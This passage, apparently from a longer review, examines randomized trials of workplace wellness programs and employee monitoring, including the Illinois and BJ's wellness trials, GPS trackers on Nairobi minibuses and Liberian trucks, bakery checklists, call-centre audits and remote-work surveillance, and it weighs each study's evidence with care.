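In the first year, with the largest bills capped, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of offering the program on monthly spending ran from a $21 decrease, roughly 4% of the average bill, to a $55 increase. If an earlier study found that offering a program cut spending by 10%, its estimate falls outside this interval.

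Jones and colleagues compared 112 earlier estimates with their own, using the effect of the offer or the effect on participants as appropriate. Their confidence intervals exclude 43 of the 55 earlier estimates for medical spending and 51 of the 57 for absence, or 84% overall.

The Illinois trial doesn't prove that 84% of the earlier estimates were wrong. The comparison treats each earlier estimate as exact, but many came from small studies with wide confidence intervals, which may overlap with the Illinois interval. A different program elsewhere could also have had a larger effect.

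Selection can't fully explain the gap, because the intervals also exclude 21 of 22 estimates from earlier randomized trials. Jones and colleagues suspect publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish striking results and leave others unpublished. Using 40 earlier studies that gave enough detail to check, they estimate that statistically insignificant results were only about a third as likely to be published as statistically significant savings.

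The 2010 review by Baicker, Cutler and Song estimated that wellness programs saved $3.27 in medical costs and $2.73 in absence costs for each dollar spent. The first year of iThrive cost $152 per invited employee, excluding paid time off and fixed costs. Even at the favorable end of the trial's 99% confidence intervals, the program would have saved $2.61 in medical costs and $0.60 in absence costs per dollar, so the intervals exclude both of the review's estimates.

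The 95% interval does not rule out that the program broke even. At its favorable end, the program saved $21 a month, or $252 a year, which is more than its $152 cost. The best estimate, however, is that spending rose slightly.

### How a program can pay without improving health

The imaginary firm spent $100,000 on a useless program. But suppose the program attracts some healthy people to jobs at the firm. Each time the firm hires a low-cost employee instead of a high-cost one, it saves $10,000 a year. Ten such hires would roughly cover the cost of the program.

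Economists call a benefit that works this way a screening device, a term unrelated to health screening. The people the employer wants are the ones who value the benefit, so it sorts people by something the employer can't easily observe or may not legally ask about.

Jones and colleagues worked out how much sorting iThrive would have needed. About 39% of employees had enrolled in the study and 56% of those invited took part, so a program on that scale would reach about 22% of the workforce. At $271 per participant, it would cost about $59 per employee. Participants' medical care cost $1,658 a year less than nonparticipants', which leaves $1,387 after paying for an extra participant's place in the program. The employer would break even if the share of employees who resemble participants rose by

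59 / 1,387 = 4.3 percentage points

An employer could end up with more such people either by keeping those it has or by hiring others. The trial provides no evidence that the offer helps keep them. After 30 months, the offer had made no detectable difference to how many employees left, and the confidence interval excludes an improvement in retention of more than 2.4 percentage points. The program might still attract such people as new hires, but the trial couldn't test this because it offered the program to existing staff.

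Any such gain would come at the expense of another employer or the state, which would have to pay for the sicker applicants' medical care. Sorting can also shift costs within a firm. If the employer gives participants cheaper insurance, the employees who miss out are disproportionately those with the highest medical bills and those in the lowest-paid quarter of the staff.

### The trial at BJ's Wholesale Club

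A university is an odd workplace, and its employees already had a good deal of control over their time. Song and Baicker (2019), in *Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes*, tested a program at BJ's, an American chain of warehouse stores. They randomly assigned 20 worksites (about 4,000 employees) to receive the program and 140 (about 29,000 employees) to receive nothing. Dietitians ran eight modules on topics such as nutrition, exercise and stress.

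Because Song and Baicker randomized whole worksites, their results include any effects that colleagues had on each other. The Illinois trial could have missed such effects, or even hidden them if the control group copied participants. However, only 3% of the control group said they had talked about iThrive with coworkers.

After 18 months, Song and Baicker found significant differences in two of 80 outcomes. At the program sites, 70% of employees said they exercised regularly, compared with 62% at the control sites, and 69% said they actively managed their weight, compared with 55%. Both differences remained significant after adjustment for the number of outcomes. But the program had no significant effect on body mass index, blood pressure, cholesterol, medical spending, absence, job tenure or job performance.

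J-PAL suggests that offering the program to whole worksites may have helped change workplace culture, which could explain why reported habits improved at BJ's. Employees may also have learned which answers were expected of them. According to MedCity News' *In another blow to workplace wellness programs, study finds no improvement*, only about 28% of employees at the program sites completed even one module in the three-year study. If the modules affected only the people who attended them, and survey respondents attended at that same rate, a 14-point rise in weight management would mean a rise of almost 50 points among attenders, which is hard to believe. Either survey respondents attended much more often than their colleagues, or habits spread to employees who didn't attend, or some of the improvement was in what employees reported and not in what they did.

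The three-year follow-up allowed twice as much time for slow benefits to emerge. It covered 25 program sites and 135 control sites, and by then the program had 12 modules. Employees at the program sites still reported better habits, but Song and Baicker again found no significant differences in measured health, medical spending, absence, tenure or performance.

Critics took this as final. *Health Affairs Kills Wellness Dead* (2021), a post on They Said What?, a blog that had long attacked the industry, announced that the trial had shown "zero impact". That goes too far, given the changes in reported habits and the difficulty of measuring spending precisely. Song and Baicker noted that a larger sample would have helped. *Study Stokes Fresh Scrutiny of Wellness Programs' Value* (SHRM, 2021) quotes their view that programs "may be worth it" for employers who want a benefit that workers value,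 but that the evidence for savings was "underwhelming".

### Activity trackers

A wellness program can also measure behavior continuously, which makes it more like monitoring. *Effectiveness of activity trackers with and without incentives to increase physical activity* (Finkelstein et al., 2016) randomly divided 800 employees of 13 organizations in Singapore into four groups. One group got no tracker, and the other three got Fitbits. For the first six months, two of the Fitbit groups also earned rewards for reaching step targets, one in cash and the other as donations to charity.

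After six months, the cash group was doing 29 more minutes of moderate or vigorous exercise a week than the group without trackers, and the charity group was doing 21 more. The Fitbit-only group was doing 16 more, but that difference was not statistically significant. Six months after the rewards stopped, the cash group no longer differed significantly from the group without trackers, and it was exercising 23 minutes a week less than the Fitbit-only group.

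That looks like crowding out, with payment replacing any willingness people had to exercise for its own sake. But the result concerns payment more than control, and the charity group kept most of its gain. Weight and blood pressure didn't improve in any group at six or twelve months.

### Evidence on the other side

The most interesting contrary result comes from *Doing Well by Making Well* (Gubler, Larkin and Pierce, 2018), which followed 111 laundry company workers at five plants, four of which offered a wellness program. The company recorded each worker's output, a much better measure of productivity than raises and promotions. Output rose by roughly 5% among participants and by about 10% among workers whose health improved.

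Jones and colleagues cite the study as a sign that wellness programs may raise productivity, and it doesn't directly contradict their own results. Workers who lift wet linen all day could gain more from better health than desk workers, and the Illinois index might also not have detected a 5% gain in output.

But neither plants nor workers were randomly assigned to the program. The study had only one comparison plant, so a new supervisor or a broken machine there could be mistaken for an effect of the program elsewhere. The 10% figure is also hard to attribute to the program because it comes from grouping workers by how their health changed afterwards, and a worker who recovers from a back injury will probably work faster with or without a wellness program. The study is a good reason to run a randomized trial where employers can count output, but it is too small to outweigh the two large trials.

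Programs for people who are already ill may also work better than programs for everyone. According to the SHRM article, a 2014 report on PepsiCo by RAND, a research institute, found that helping workers manage chronic diseases can cut costs significantly, whereas encouraging healthier lifestyles may not. This is consistent with the Illinois results, where the employees with the highest medical bills tended not to take part. Jones and colleagues say that their results don't rule out benefits for particular groups, or for people who didn't take part but would have gained if they had.

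Studies without a comparison group are still being published. *Improvements in body composition, functional capacity, and cardiovascular fitness* reports that health workers in the United Arab Emirates lost weight and became fitter during a 90-day program. It rightly recommends randomized trials to confirm this, since people often join a fitness program just when they have decided to get fit.

### Wellness programs as data collection

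A wellness program produces a detailed record of employees' health. The Illinois program collected employees' weight, blood pressure, cholesterol and answers to lifestyle questions. The researchers also counted gym visits using card swipes that the university already stored under each employee's ID number.

Employees can usually decline to take part, but American law lets employers attach rewards or penalties worth up to 30% of the cost of health coverage. Jones and colleagues point out that the average family plan cost $18,764 in 2017, so refusing could cost an employee more than $5,000 a year.

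A much smaller sum caused a dispute in West Virginia. The state's insurance plan for public employees intended to have members earn points through Go365, a wellness app from the insurer Humana that can track steps and other activity. Members who didn't would pay $25 more a month and have a deductible $500 higher. Teachers objected to the penalties and to handing over the data, and the app joined pay and insurance costs among the grievances behind their statewide strike in 2018. The state withdrew the penalties.

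BenefitsPRO (2019) reported that a five-year study of 10,598 Humana employees who used Go365 found improvements on virtually every measure. But the study covered only participants, so its results are open to the same doubts as the first comparison at Illinois, and they don't show how people react when refusing to participate costs them money.

A field experiment at a Chinese harbor addresses that reaction more directly. *Monitoring of Workplace Health* (Chen, Chen and Vogelsang, 2025) is a registered plan to give smartwatches to randomly chosen teams of crane drivers from February to May 2025. The watches record location, heart rate, steps and sleep quality, and are meant to detect possible workplace incidents. They send data to the company only while the driver is at work, and drivers can refuse the watches. The researchers planned to measure productivity and to ask drivers whether they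 saw the watch as care or surveillance.

The registry entry lists no results. With 16 teams and about 82 drivers, the experiment could detect a large change in productivity but would probably miss a small one. Some drivers may also see the watch as care while others see it as surveillance. If so, an average effect near zero could result from opposite reactions that cancel out.

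## Randomized trials of monitoring in vehicles, factories and shops

Employers were tracking vehicles and inspecting work long before crane drivers wore smartwatches. Several randomized trials have measured the effects of increasing or reducing such monitoring. These trials are closer to AI monitoring than the wellness trials are, because the employer learns how people work and can act on it.

### Minibuses in Nairobi

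Privately owned minibuses called matatus carry most of Nairobi's commuters. A matatu's owner hires a driver by the day and sets a target for the fares the driver must hand over by evening. The driver keeps any fares above the target, and the owner pays for repairs. A driver stuck in traffic therefore has a good reason to take a bumpy, unlicensed back road, which can bring in extra fares but damage the minibus.

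*Monitoring in Small Firms* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2024) reports a randomized trial of trackers in 255 matatus (Kenyan minibuses), each belonging to an owner who had only one. For six months, 126 randomly chosen owners had an app that showed the vehicle's location, route, mileage and hours, with alerts for speeding and sharp braking. The other 129 owners couldn't see the data. The app couldn't count passengers, so no owner knew how much money the driver had collected. The paper's 2021 draft, *Monitoring in Target Contracts*, describes the design in detail.

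The researchers told every driver about the tracker, but not whether the owner could see its data. The trial therefore measures only the effect of giving the owner the data. If the tracker itself also made drivers in the control group more careful, the results understate the full effect of tracking.

About 70% of owners with the app checked it every week. By the sixth month, their drivers were working almost an hour and a half longer each day than drivers in the control group, about 10% more, on days that already lasted 14 hours. They also stayed about 400 meters closer to their licensed routes on average. Repair costs fell by $2 a day, or 46%. Total fares hardly changed, and the owners' profits rose by roughly $4.40 a day, or 12%, in the fourth and fifth months. UC Santa Cruz's news article on the published version, *Transit systems in Kenya demonstrate some potential upsides of worker monitoring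 technologies* (2024), gives similar figures.

Repairs account for less than half of the extra profit. Some of the rest probably came out of the drivers' earnings. Kelley explains in *Bad incentives put the brakes on firm growth* that drivers who miss the target are supposed to hand over everything they collected, but in practice they understate their fares to keep something to live on. Drivers whose owners had the app understated their fares by about $1 a day less, which shifted that money from driver to owner without improving anyone's driving.

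### A bargain that needed a tracker

The data also let owners offer drivers a lower target in return for keeping to the main road. Suppose the back road brings in $3 of extra fares and does $5 of damage. If the owner cut the target by $4, the driver would lose $3 in fares but hand over $4 less, and the owner would receive $4 less but save $5 on repairs, so each would gain $1. Without a tracker, the owner can't safely offer this, because the driver could accept the lower target and take the back road anyway.

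Owners with the app lowered their daily targets by about 5%, according to UC Santa Cruz. The average target at the start was about $31, so the cut was worth around $1.50 a day. Kelley reported an earlier estimate of 4.1%, which was not statistically significant. On either estimate, drivers got modest compensation for a much longer day.

To work out whether drivers were better or worse off, Kelley and colleagues built a model in which a day's work is worth

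expected fares − target − burden of driving

to the driver. They estimated the burden from how owners and drivers behaved. In the model, monitoring reduces the long-run value of the job to the driver by $31, from $442, and raises the value of the arrangement to the owner by $41. The two together gain only $10, so most of the owner's gain is the driver's loss.

The drivers were more positive. At the end of the trial, 98% said they preferred driving with the device because the owner trusted them more, UC Santa Cruz reports. The model doesn't account for the value of being trusted, so it may overstate what drivers lost. But drivers gave up nothing by telling an interviewer this, and the survey didn't offer them the choice of returning to their old hours.

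This is almost the reverse of the crowding out that Frey described. Matatu owners were already suspicious, and drivers who did a good job had no way to prove it. A tracker can help an honest driver in that position.

The trackers did less for passengers. Speeding and sharp-braking alerts did not fall, even though the app reported them to owners. Owners seem to have used the data mainly to curb the bad driving that cost them money. In a separate test, the researchers paid randomly chosen drivers $6 a day for driving safely, which cut speeding alerts by 33% and sharp-braking alerts by 17%. Kelley concludes that safer driving will need more targeted measures, although the university's article presents public safety as the trackers' most obvious potential benefit.

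### Cameras and pay in Indian schools

In *Incentives Work*, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012) studied small rural schools in India with one teacher each, where teachers were often absent. In randomly chosen schools, a pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day with a camera that stamped the date and time. The teacher's pay depended automatically on how many days the photographs confirmed, whereas matatu owners could decide for themselves what to do with their data.

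Teacher absence fell by 21 percentage points compared with the control schools, and pupils' test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations, a worthwhile gain for a program that didn't change what teachers taught. Rewarding attendance doesn't seem to have drawn effort away from harder-to-measure tasks, as Holmstrom and Milgrom feared such rewards could, perhaps because teachers have to be in the room to do those tasks too.

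The trial changed monitoring and pay together, so simply comparing the two groups of schools can't separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues tried to separate them with a statistical model of teachers' daily choices and found that teachers responded strongly to the money. The trial is therefore good evidence for paying people by verified attendance, but much weaker evidence that cameras would have worked without the link to pay.

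### Trucks in Liberia

In *Monitoring and Intrinsic Motivation*, De Rochambeau (2017) offered Liberian trucking managers free GPS trackers and installation for randomly selected trucks in a sample of 150. Rain and dirt roads make journey times so unpredictable that a driver can take a long break, or carry paying passengers on the side, without the manager suspecting. Drivers knew about the trackers and what managers could see.

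Tracked drivers completed their routes 58% faster, partly by taking shorter breaks, with no increase in accidents or maintenance costs. The 58% is the effect on trucks that got a tracker. A year after the start, managers had still declined to install one on 35% of the selected trucks, so the average effect across all selected trucks was roughly 38% (0.65 × 58%).

Both figures depend on interviews. Trucks in the control group had no trackers, so de Rochambeau asked drivers and managers how long journeys and breaks took. The results were similar whether she used the drivers' answers or the managers', which is reassuring, but a tracker could change the answers as well as the driving. A driver who used to claim falsely that he had lost a day stuck in mud would have to stop once the manager could check. Some of the 58% may therefore reflect more honest reporting of journey times.

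The refusals were selective, with managers putting trackers on the trucks of drivers who had been slower, had more accidents and broken more rules. They also had worse relationships with these drivers, who typically came from a different county than the managers, which in Liberia matters in much the way ethnic group does. A simple comparison of tracked and untracked trucks would therefore have underestimated the trackers' effect, the opposite of the mistake in the wellness studies.

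De Rochambeau uses a version of crowding out to explain why a manager would turn down a free tracking device for a good driver. Arriving on time shows the manager that an untracked driver is reliable, but a tracked driver may only be avoiding trouble. If drivers work hard partly for the manager's good opinion, tracking takes away some of the reason to do so.

Some of the evidence has simpler explanations. A manager who already trusts a driver gains little from a tracker, and even a free one takes some effort. The trackers also had little or no effect on the speed of drivers who were already fast, but those drivers had less room to improve. The deterrence model also predicts little or no effect on anyone who wasn't slacking.

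Deterrence can't easily explain why some things got worse. Monitoring made drivers who had worked hard before the trial follow the manager's rules less closely and take worse care of their trucks, neither of which the GPS recorded directly. These drivers also reported less job satisfaction and a worse relationship with the manager. This is some of the best field evidence for crowding out, but it must depend on a small number of people, because the trial had 150 trucks in total and managers kept trackers away from many of the best drivers.

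### Extra inspections at a Chinese car factory

Neither vehicle trial provides much evidence about resignations. In *Money or Monitoring*, Cai, Luo and Wang (2025) studied resignations at a Chinese electric-car maker where about a quarter of new workers left within ten days. Its production-line workers belong to stations of two or three people. Plant staff from outside the team already visited each station about 11 times a week, for around five minutes each time.

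The researchers took 79 stations that included at least one new worker and randomly assigned about 40% to receive one more visit a week for six weeks. The treatment group had 116 workers and the control group 200. During the extra visit, which added about eight minutes, an inspector filled in a form in front of the workers, rating each one on production, safety, quality, attitude and overall performance. According to records, the factory carried out an average of only 0.76 extra visits a week, and completed forms turned up for only about 30% of the workers who should have had one.

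Team managers' monthly ratings of the workers rose by 3.1 points, from an average of about 81 out of 100. Performance bonuses, net of fines, rose by 23 RMB (a few dollars) a month. Hours and regular earnings did not change significantly. But the share of workers still at the firm at year's end was 12.5 percentage points lower in the treatment group, and the gap began about a week after the visits started.

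The ratings deserve some caution. The team managers who gave them also kept the weekly logs of visits, so they could see which stations were getting more visits and may have assumed the work there had improved. Bonuses depend partly on what inspectors record, and an extra visit gives an inspector another chance to notice something good. A count of faulty cars would be more convincing evidence than either.

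The effect on resignations doesn't have this problem, since the firm knows who left. But it is surprisingly large for eight minutes a week, and with about 300 workers the true effect could be much smaller. Cai and colleagues found no sign that the visits mainly drove out poor performers, which would have made the resignations less harmful to the firm.

They put the cost of hiring, training and equipping a new worker at 2,193 RMB, so the extra resignations cost 0.125 × 2,193, or about 274 RMB per monitored worker. To estimate the benefit, they valued each rating point at 17.5 RMB a month, using the pay of permanent workers, and added the 23 RMB in bonuses. The benefit came to about 78 RMB a month, or 116 RMB over six weeks. The firm therefore lost 158 RMB per monitored worker, or about 175 RMB including the inspectors' time.

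This calculation runs only to the end of the visits. If the firm had continued them and the better work had lasted without causing any more resignations, it would have broken even after about four months. It would never have broken even if people had kept leaving at the same rate. Six weeks is too short to tell which would have happened.

The same trial also tested a signing bonus of 1,600 RMB, nearly half a month's pay. The bonus increased hours and raised the share of workers who stayed until the end of the year by about 19 percentage points, but it did not improve their ratings. Cai and colleagues conclude that bonuses are more cost-effective. But workers had to repay the bonus if they left before the end of December, when the researchers measured retention, so some may have been planning to leave once they could keep the money.

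When an inspector finds a problem, plant staff can take it up with the worker on the spot. In a summary of the trial, Cai and colleagues say that this feedback and guidance is the likely reason quality improved. The trial can't show how much of the gain would remain if a camera replaced the inspector and nobody explained the score. It also can't show whether people left because of being watched, the form or the inspector.

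### Removing checklists from German bakeries

In *Is This Really Kneaded?*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2026) tested whether reducing monitoring would keep employees from leaving a German bakery chain with 145 stores. Employees had complained for years about checklists. The researchers listed 22 checklists and asked 18 workers and 21 store managers how long each one took and whether it helped. Workers said they spent over five hours a week on checklists, and store managers said over eight.

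Five checklists took workers a lot of time for little perceived benefit. The firm would not change the three that concerned baking, which left the operational checklist and the daily protocol. Employees had to sign the operational checklist every day to confirm that they had, for example, smiled at customers and handled the doughnuts correctly. In the daily protocol, they recorded the cash in each register, products that had sold out, computer problems and messages for the next shift. Head office seldom looked at either, but employees could lose their jobs for failing to complete one or filling it in falsely.

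In April 2021 the firm dropped both checklists in a randomly chosen half of its stores. Over the next ten months, sales in those stores were 2.7% higher than in the others. Food waste and theft, which the firm measures together, did not increase, and undercover shoppers gave similar scores to both groups. Four store managers quit in the stores without the checklists, compared with ten in the stores that kept them.

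Friebel and colleagues explain when removing a checklist should pay with a short formula. The gain is

c + θ − mpk

where c is the cost of the time it takes, θ is the harm done by making people feel distrusted, p is the chance of a problem that the staff wouldn't otherwise solve, k is what the problem costs, and m is the chance that the checklist catches it. Say a store has a 10% chance each day of a problem that costs €200, and the checklist prevents half of these. The checklist then saves €10 a day. If filling it in takes €8 worth of time, it is worth keeping unless the resentment costs more than €2.

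The trial provides only indirect evidence about θ. Sales did not rise more in stores that had spent longer on the daily protocol, so saved time is probably not the main explanation. RFBerlin's *When Checklists Backfire* reports that, on a seven-point scale, employees rated trust between themselves and head office at an average of 5.5 in stores without the checklists and 5.2 in stores with them. Their commitment to the store averaged 5.1 and 4.8, respectively. Only about a third of workers answered the survey.

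The announcement may also have contributed. The chief operating officer wrote to the stores losing the checklists that the firm trusted them to follow its rules. A firm that removed the same forms without expressing trust might benefit less. Employees also remained under considerable control, since the undercover shoppers kept coming and a weekly newsletter repeated much of the operational checklist.

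The average effect on sales, 2.7%, is also uncertain. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time, or 15% after Friebel and colleagues adjust for having two main outcomes. After the trial, the firm put both groups of stores on the same rules, and the gap shrank to 1.6% instead of disappearing. Some of the benefit may have lasted, or some of the original gap may have been due to chance.

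The common rules were a compromise in which the firm abolished the operational checklist everywhere but brought back the daily protocol. On a seven-point scale, managers of the stores in the trial rated their agreement with dropping the checklist at 6.0 on average, and with dropping the protocol at only 3.1. In terms of the formula, both took time, but the protocol gave the next shift information it needed, while the checklist mostly listed things people already knew they should do.

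### When monitoring paid, and for whom

Monitoring produced large gains where employers had seen very little of the work. A matatu owner or a Liberian trucking manager knew very little about what happened between morning and evening, and the Indian teachers worked alone. By contrast, the Chinese stations already had 11 visits a week, and the German bakeries had 22 checklists. The deterrence model predicts this pattern, but the countries and jobs differ too much for five trials to prove it.

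The price of replacing people matters as well. In the Chinese trial, monitoring brought in about 99 RMB per worker after paying the inspectors and caused an extra 0.125 resignations. It would have broken even at a firm that could replace a worker for

99 / 0.125 = 792 RMB

instead of 2,193. So the same visits could lose money with workers who take weeks to train and make money with workers who can start tomorrow, although both groups dislike them equally.

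At the bakery chain, removing the checklists lowered the monthly resignation rate among trained employees by 0.44 percentage points, or about a third. The rate among untrained employees rose by 0.64 points, and resignations overall did not change. Friebel and colleagues estimate that replacing a trained employee costs about €6,000, compared with €720 for an untrained one, and the firm was happy with the exchange. The researchers suggest that people who were still learning the job found the checklists useful. If so, the removal took away a useful aid from the least experienced staff while ridding the others of a nuisance.

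Local managers often knew where monitoring would help. The Liberian managers picked out the drivers who had the most to gain from a tracker. In Germany, the researchers tested this kind of knowledge by asking the chain's 15 regional managers, before the random draw, to predict whether dropping the checklists would work in each store. The managers said yes for about half of the stores. In those stores, removing the checklists raised sales by 5.2% and cut resignations among trained staff by about two-thirds. In the others, it had roughly no effect on either.

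Friebel and colleagues could not reproduce these predictions from the data they had on each store, such as its size, past performance and employees' average length of service. The regional managers gave reasons such as a team communicating well or disliking strict rules. An employer that monitors everybody the same way, or uses software to choose whom to watch from personnel records, may miss what a good supervisor knows. Still, that knowledge would not have increased the bakery's profits, because dropping the checklists did no harm in the stores where the managers expected it to fail.

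## Randomized trials of monitoring in call centers and remote work

The German bakery chain told its staff that it was dropping the checklists because it trusted them. In 1994, an American telephone fundraising company cut back its checks at some call centers without telling the staff there. Its experiment shows how people respond when only the chance of getting caught falls.

### Secret changes to audits at a fundraising company

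The company's employees phoned people to ask for donations to nonprofits. They earned a base wage plus a bonus for exceeding a target number of pledges, and the company paid the bonus before the donations arrived, so an employee could earn more by inventing pledges. To discourage this, head office called back a sample of donors. Each week it told employees and their supervisors which pledges were bad and deducted them from the bonus. Employees knew about the callbacks but not how many there were. A callback cost as much as the original call, so the chief executive wanted as few as possible.

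*Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) analyzes a 14-week experiment in which a company varied how often it audited pledges at its 16 sites. Over the previous 60 weeks, the company had lowered the audit rate at all sites from 25% to 10% of pledges. For the experiment, it lowered the rate to 5% at 12 sites and raised it back to 25% at the other four. At those four, it shared only some of the results with employees, so that it could count false pledges accurately while employees believed that few pledges were being checked. The apparent audit rate was zero for eight weeks and then 10% at one site, fell from 2% to zero at another, fell from 5% to 2% at a third, and stayed at 10% at the last. These apparent rates were randomly assigned among the four sites.

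The researchers called a pledge suspicious if the phone number was disconnected, or if the person who answered denied pledging or said they had only wanted information. If a donor had changed their mind, the researchers attributed it to bad luck. There were about two suspicious pledges for every 100 good ones. The table gives the estimated increase at each apparent audit rate, compared with a rate of 25%.

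| Apparent audit rate | Extra suspicious pledges per 100 good ones, all sites | The same, four experimental sites |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 2% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0% | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Removing audits more than doubled the rate of suspicious pledges, while cutting the audit rate from 25% to 10% made little difference. This is roughly what the deterrence model predicts, since a modest sample of checks is enough to deter most people from cheating for a small gain. The contrast between no audits and some audits is more reliable than the figures in the middle of the table. The company made its earlier cuts at every site, so other changes over that year could have affected those figures, and only four sites had randomly assigned rates.

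Employees quickly noticed the absence of audits. At the site that appeared to have none, suspicious pledges among employees who had answered a survey rose from 81 in the first week to 124 in the second. Nagin and colleagues roughly calculate that, with a 10% audit rate, an employee who invents four pledges a week has about a 25% chance of hearing about no bad calls that week. If three such employees compare notes, the chance that none of them has heard about a bad call is under 2%, so they can reasonably conclude that the checks have stopped.

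### Who cheated and who didn't

Most employees did not take advantage of the lack of apparent audits at one site. Of the 39 surveyed there, 16 had more suspicious pledges in the second week than in the first. Over the whole experiment, the median employee had almost no suspicious pledges in a typical week, while an employee at the 95th percentile had about three to ten.

Among surveyed employees, each suspicious pledge that went unreported in the first week was associated with an average of 1.27 more in the second. This is partly because people who cheat one week tend to cheat the next. Using only the differences that came from the assigned audit rates, the researchers estimated an increase of 0.7 to 0.8 per unreported pledge over the full 14 weeks.

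Employees' attitudes toward their employer made a large difference. Just before the experiment, they had said whether the company cared about them, took advantage of them and was a good place to work. Each unreported pledge in the first week was associated with 0.89 suspicious pledges in the second week among employees with a better than average opinion of the company, and with 1.60 among those with a worse opinion.

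Employees who expected to struggle to find an equivalent job responded more strongly than those who thought it would be easy, with 1.31 suspicious pledges compared with 0.73. This result fits the deterrence model less well, because employees with more to lose from dismissal should have been more cautious. Nagin and colleagues speculate that some people expected trouble finding work because they knew they had problems with self-control. The company also rarely punished a few bad calls with anything worse than a deduction, which may help explain the result.

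The experiment doesn't show that treating employees better reduces cheating, because it didn't randomly assign their attitudes. Cheating may shape those attitudes, since an employee who is already inventing pledges has a motive to decide that the company deserves it. The experiment also doesn't test crowding out, because employees can't feel trusted as a result of a cut in monitoring that their employer is hiding from them.

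### Explaining surveillance to freelancers

In *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, Kala and Lyons (2025) randomized both monitoring and what they told workers about it. They hired freelancers through Upwork for a data-entry job. For the first two hours, everyone worked under software that sent the employer screenshots and a summary of activity every ten minutes. Kala and Lyons then split the workers at the median number of cells entered correctly, told them how they had done, and randomly assigned the workers in each half to one of three conditions for the remaining six hours.

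Clark reports in *Digital Monitoring is No Substitute for Engaged Management for Remote Work Success*, an article from Lyons's university, that the trial had 434 workers, so each of the six groups had about 70. Clark also gives the sizes of the two falls in output. *Clarity Matters When Monitoring Remote Workers*, a blog post, adds that output held steady when the employer gave a reason.

| Workers | Software | Reason given | Output |
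|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Stays on | None | Comparison group |
| Strong | Can be switched off | They had performed well | Stable |
| Strong | Can be switched off | None | 17% lower |
| Weak | Can be switched off | None | Comparison group |
| Weak | Stays on | They needed to improve | Stable |
| Weak | Stays on | None | 17% lower |

On average, surveillance had no significant effect on performance. But among workers who were given no reason for the surveillance, strong performers did better with the software on, and weak performers did better with the option to switch it off. Opposite effects like these can cancel out in an average. For example, if each half of a workforce produces 100 units in its better condition and 83 in its worse one, the average is 91.5 whether the software stays on for everybody or everybody can switch it off.

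### Did the software help, or did the silence hurt?

Scientific American reports a fall of nearly 20% among strong workers and mentions both interpretations of it. Either the software had been keeping them productive and they slackened without it, or they could manage without it but reacted badly to an unexplained decision.

The workers who were given a reason could also switch the software off, and their output didn't fall, which is evidence against the idea that the software had been helping. Hearing "you have earned this" could have motivated them enough to make up for the lost monitoring, but the praise would have had to offset the loss almost exactly. Strong workers who no longer had to use the software also didn't report being more satisfied with the job. Clark reports that they wanted more money instead. For the software to have been helping these workers, it would also have to help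 strong workers while harming weak ones, even though weak workers presumably have more slack for it to remove.

It is also hard to blame the harm on the lack of a reason, because the comparison groups didn't get one either. Their employer praised workers but left the software on, or criticized them but let them switch it off, which is harder to understand than the opposite. Yet these workers did as well as the ones who got a reason. For strong workers, this may be because nothing changed, so there was nothing to explain. That doesn't work for weak workers, whose output was lower when nothing changed.

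The trial favors the view that output fell because workers got no explanation, rather than because the software was removed, but not by as much as the headline suggests. "Stable" means only that the researchers found no clear fall among about 70 people. It could have helped to include another group of strong workers who were told that the software license had expired, which would have given them a reason without any praise. If their output had held up, the lack of explanation would be to blame for the fall, but if it had dropped by 17%, the software would look useful.

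Lyons told Clark that investing in managers is "probably a better use of resources" than investing in monitoring technology, but the trial didn't compare those two investments. It compared messages that differed by about a sentence. Its practical lesson is that an employer that keeps or removes monitoring should give the reason, which costs much less than either investment.

Telling workers why they are or aren't monitored is different from telling them what the software records, which is what people usually mean by transparency. Daniel Ravid, a management researcher, told Scientific American that in his pooled analysis of earlier studies, workers who understood how their employer monitored them and how it would use the data had a greater sense of fairness and more job satisfaction. In the Upwork trial, all the workers knew about the screenshots, but only some knew why they, in particular,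 would or wouldn't be subject to them.

### An automatic limit on skipped work

A trial on another online marketplace, Amazon Mechanical Turk, comes closer to isolating resentment of control. Herz and Zihlmann (2025), in *Adverse effects of control?*, paid workers $1 to extract five pieces of information from each of 20 pictures of lacrosse matches. Workers could skip a picture by marking it unreadable, although only two were, and they got paid whatever they did. The researchers then offered a second round. A randomly chosen group got the same terms, while the others were told that a computer would count the pictures they marked unreadable and that they would earn nothing if they marked more than eight.

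The limit was designed not to work as a deterrent, since a lazy worker could mark a picture as readable and type in nonsense. Any change in output should therefore come mainly from how people felt about the check. Output fell by 5.5% on average. It fell by 8.7% among workers who had put more time than most into the first round, and didn't fall among the rest. It fell by 20.5% on the hardest third of the pictures and by 8.3% on the middle third, with no significant change on the easiest third.

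This fits Frey's account of crowding out, in which control does the most harm among people who were already doing more than they had to. Another possible explanation, a less emotional one, is that workers who had been struggling conscientiously through difficult pictures took the limit of eight to mean that the employer didn't mind a few failures. Both very poor and very good performances became rarer, as we would expect if people treated the limit as a guide to normal work.

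Either way, an employer who looks only at the average would underestimate the damage if the difficult cases are the valuable ones. They often are, because nobody else manages to handle them.

### Phone calls to herders in Kenya

Monitoring had better results in northern Kenya, where the monitors explained in some detail what they had seen. In *Conspicuous Monitoring and Remote Work*, Jensen, Lyons and colleagues (2020) studied 113 young herders who photographed grazing land with a smartphone app over five months in 2015. For each picture, the herder recorded whether it showed grass, trees or bushes and how many cattle the land could support. Researchers hoped to use the data to help direct resources such as emergency aid.

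Herders earned between $0.05 and $0.40 for each submission and could make up to ten a day, in daylight and at least an hour apart. Pay didn't depend on the quality of the photograph or the accuracy of the answers. The project could dismiss a herder for careless work and take back the phone, but it never dismissed anyone.

The researchers randomly chose 34 herders to get a monitoring call from their supervisor every five days, and another 34 to get a check-in call. The other 45 got no calls. In a check-in call, the supervisor said how many submissions the herder had sent the day before and how many he had marked as showing grass. In a monitoring call, the supervisor also said how many of the answers about grass seemed right and how many photographs were very poor, and reminded the herder to stand back and avoid blur. Pay and the rules on dismissal stayed the same for everyone.

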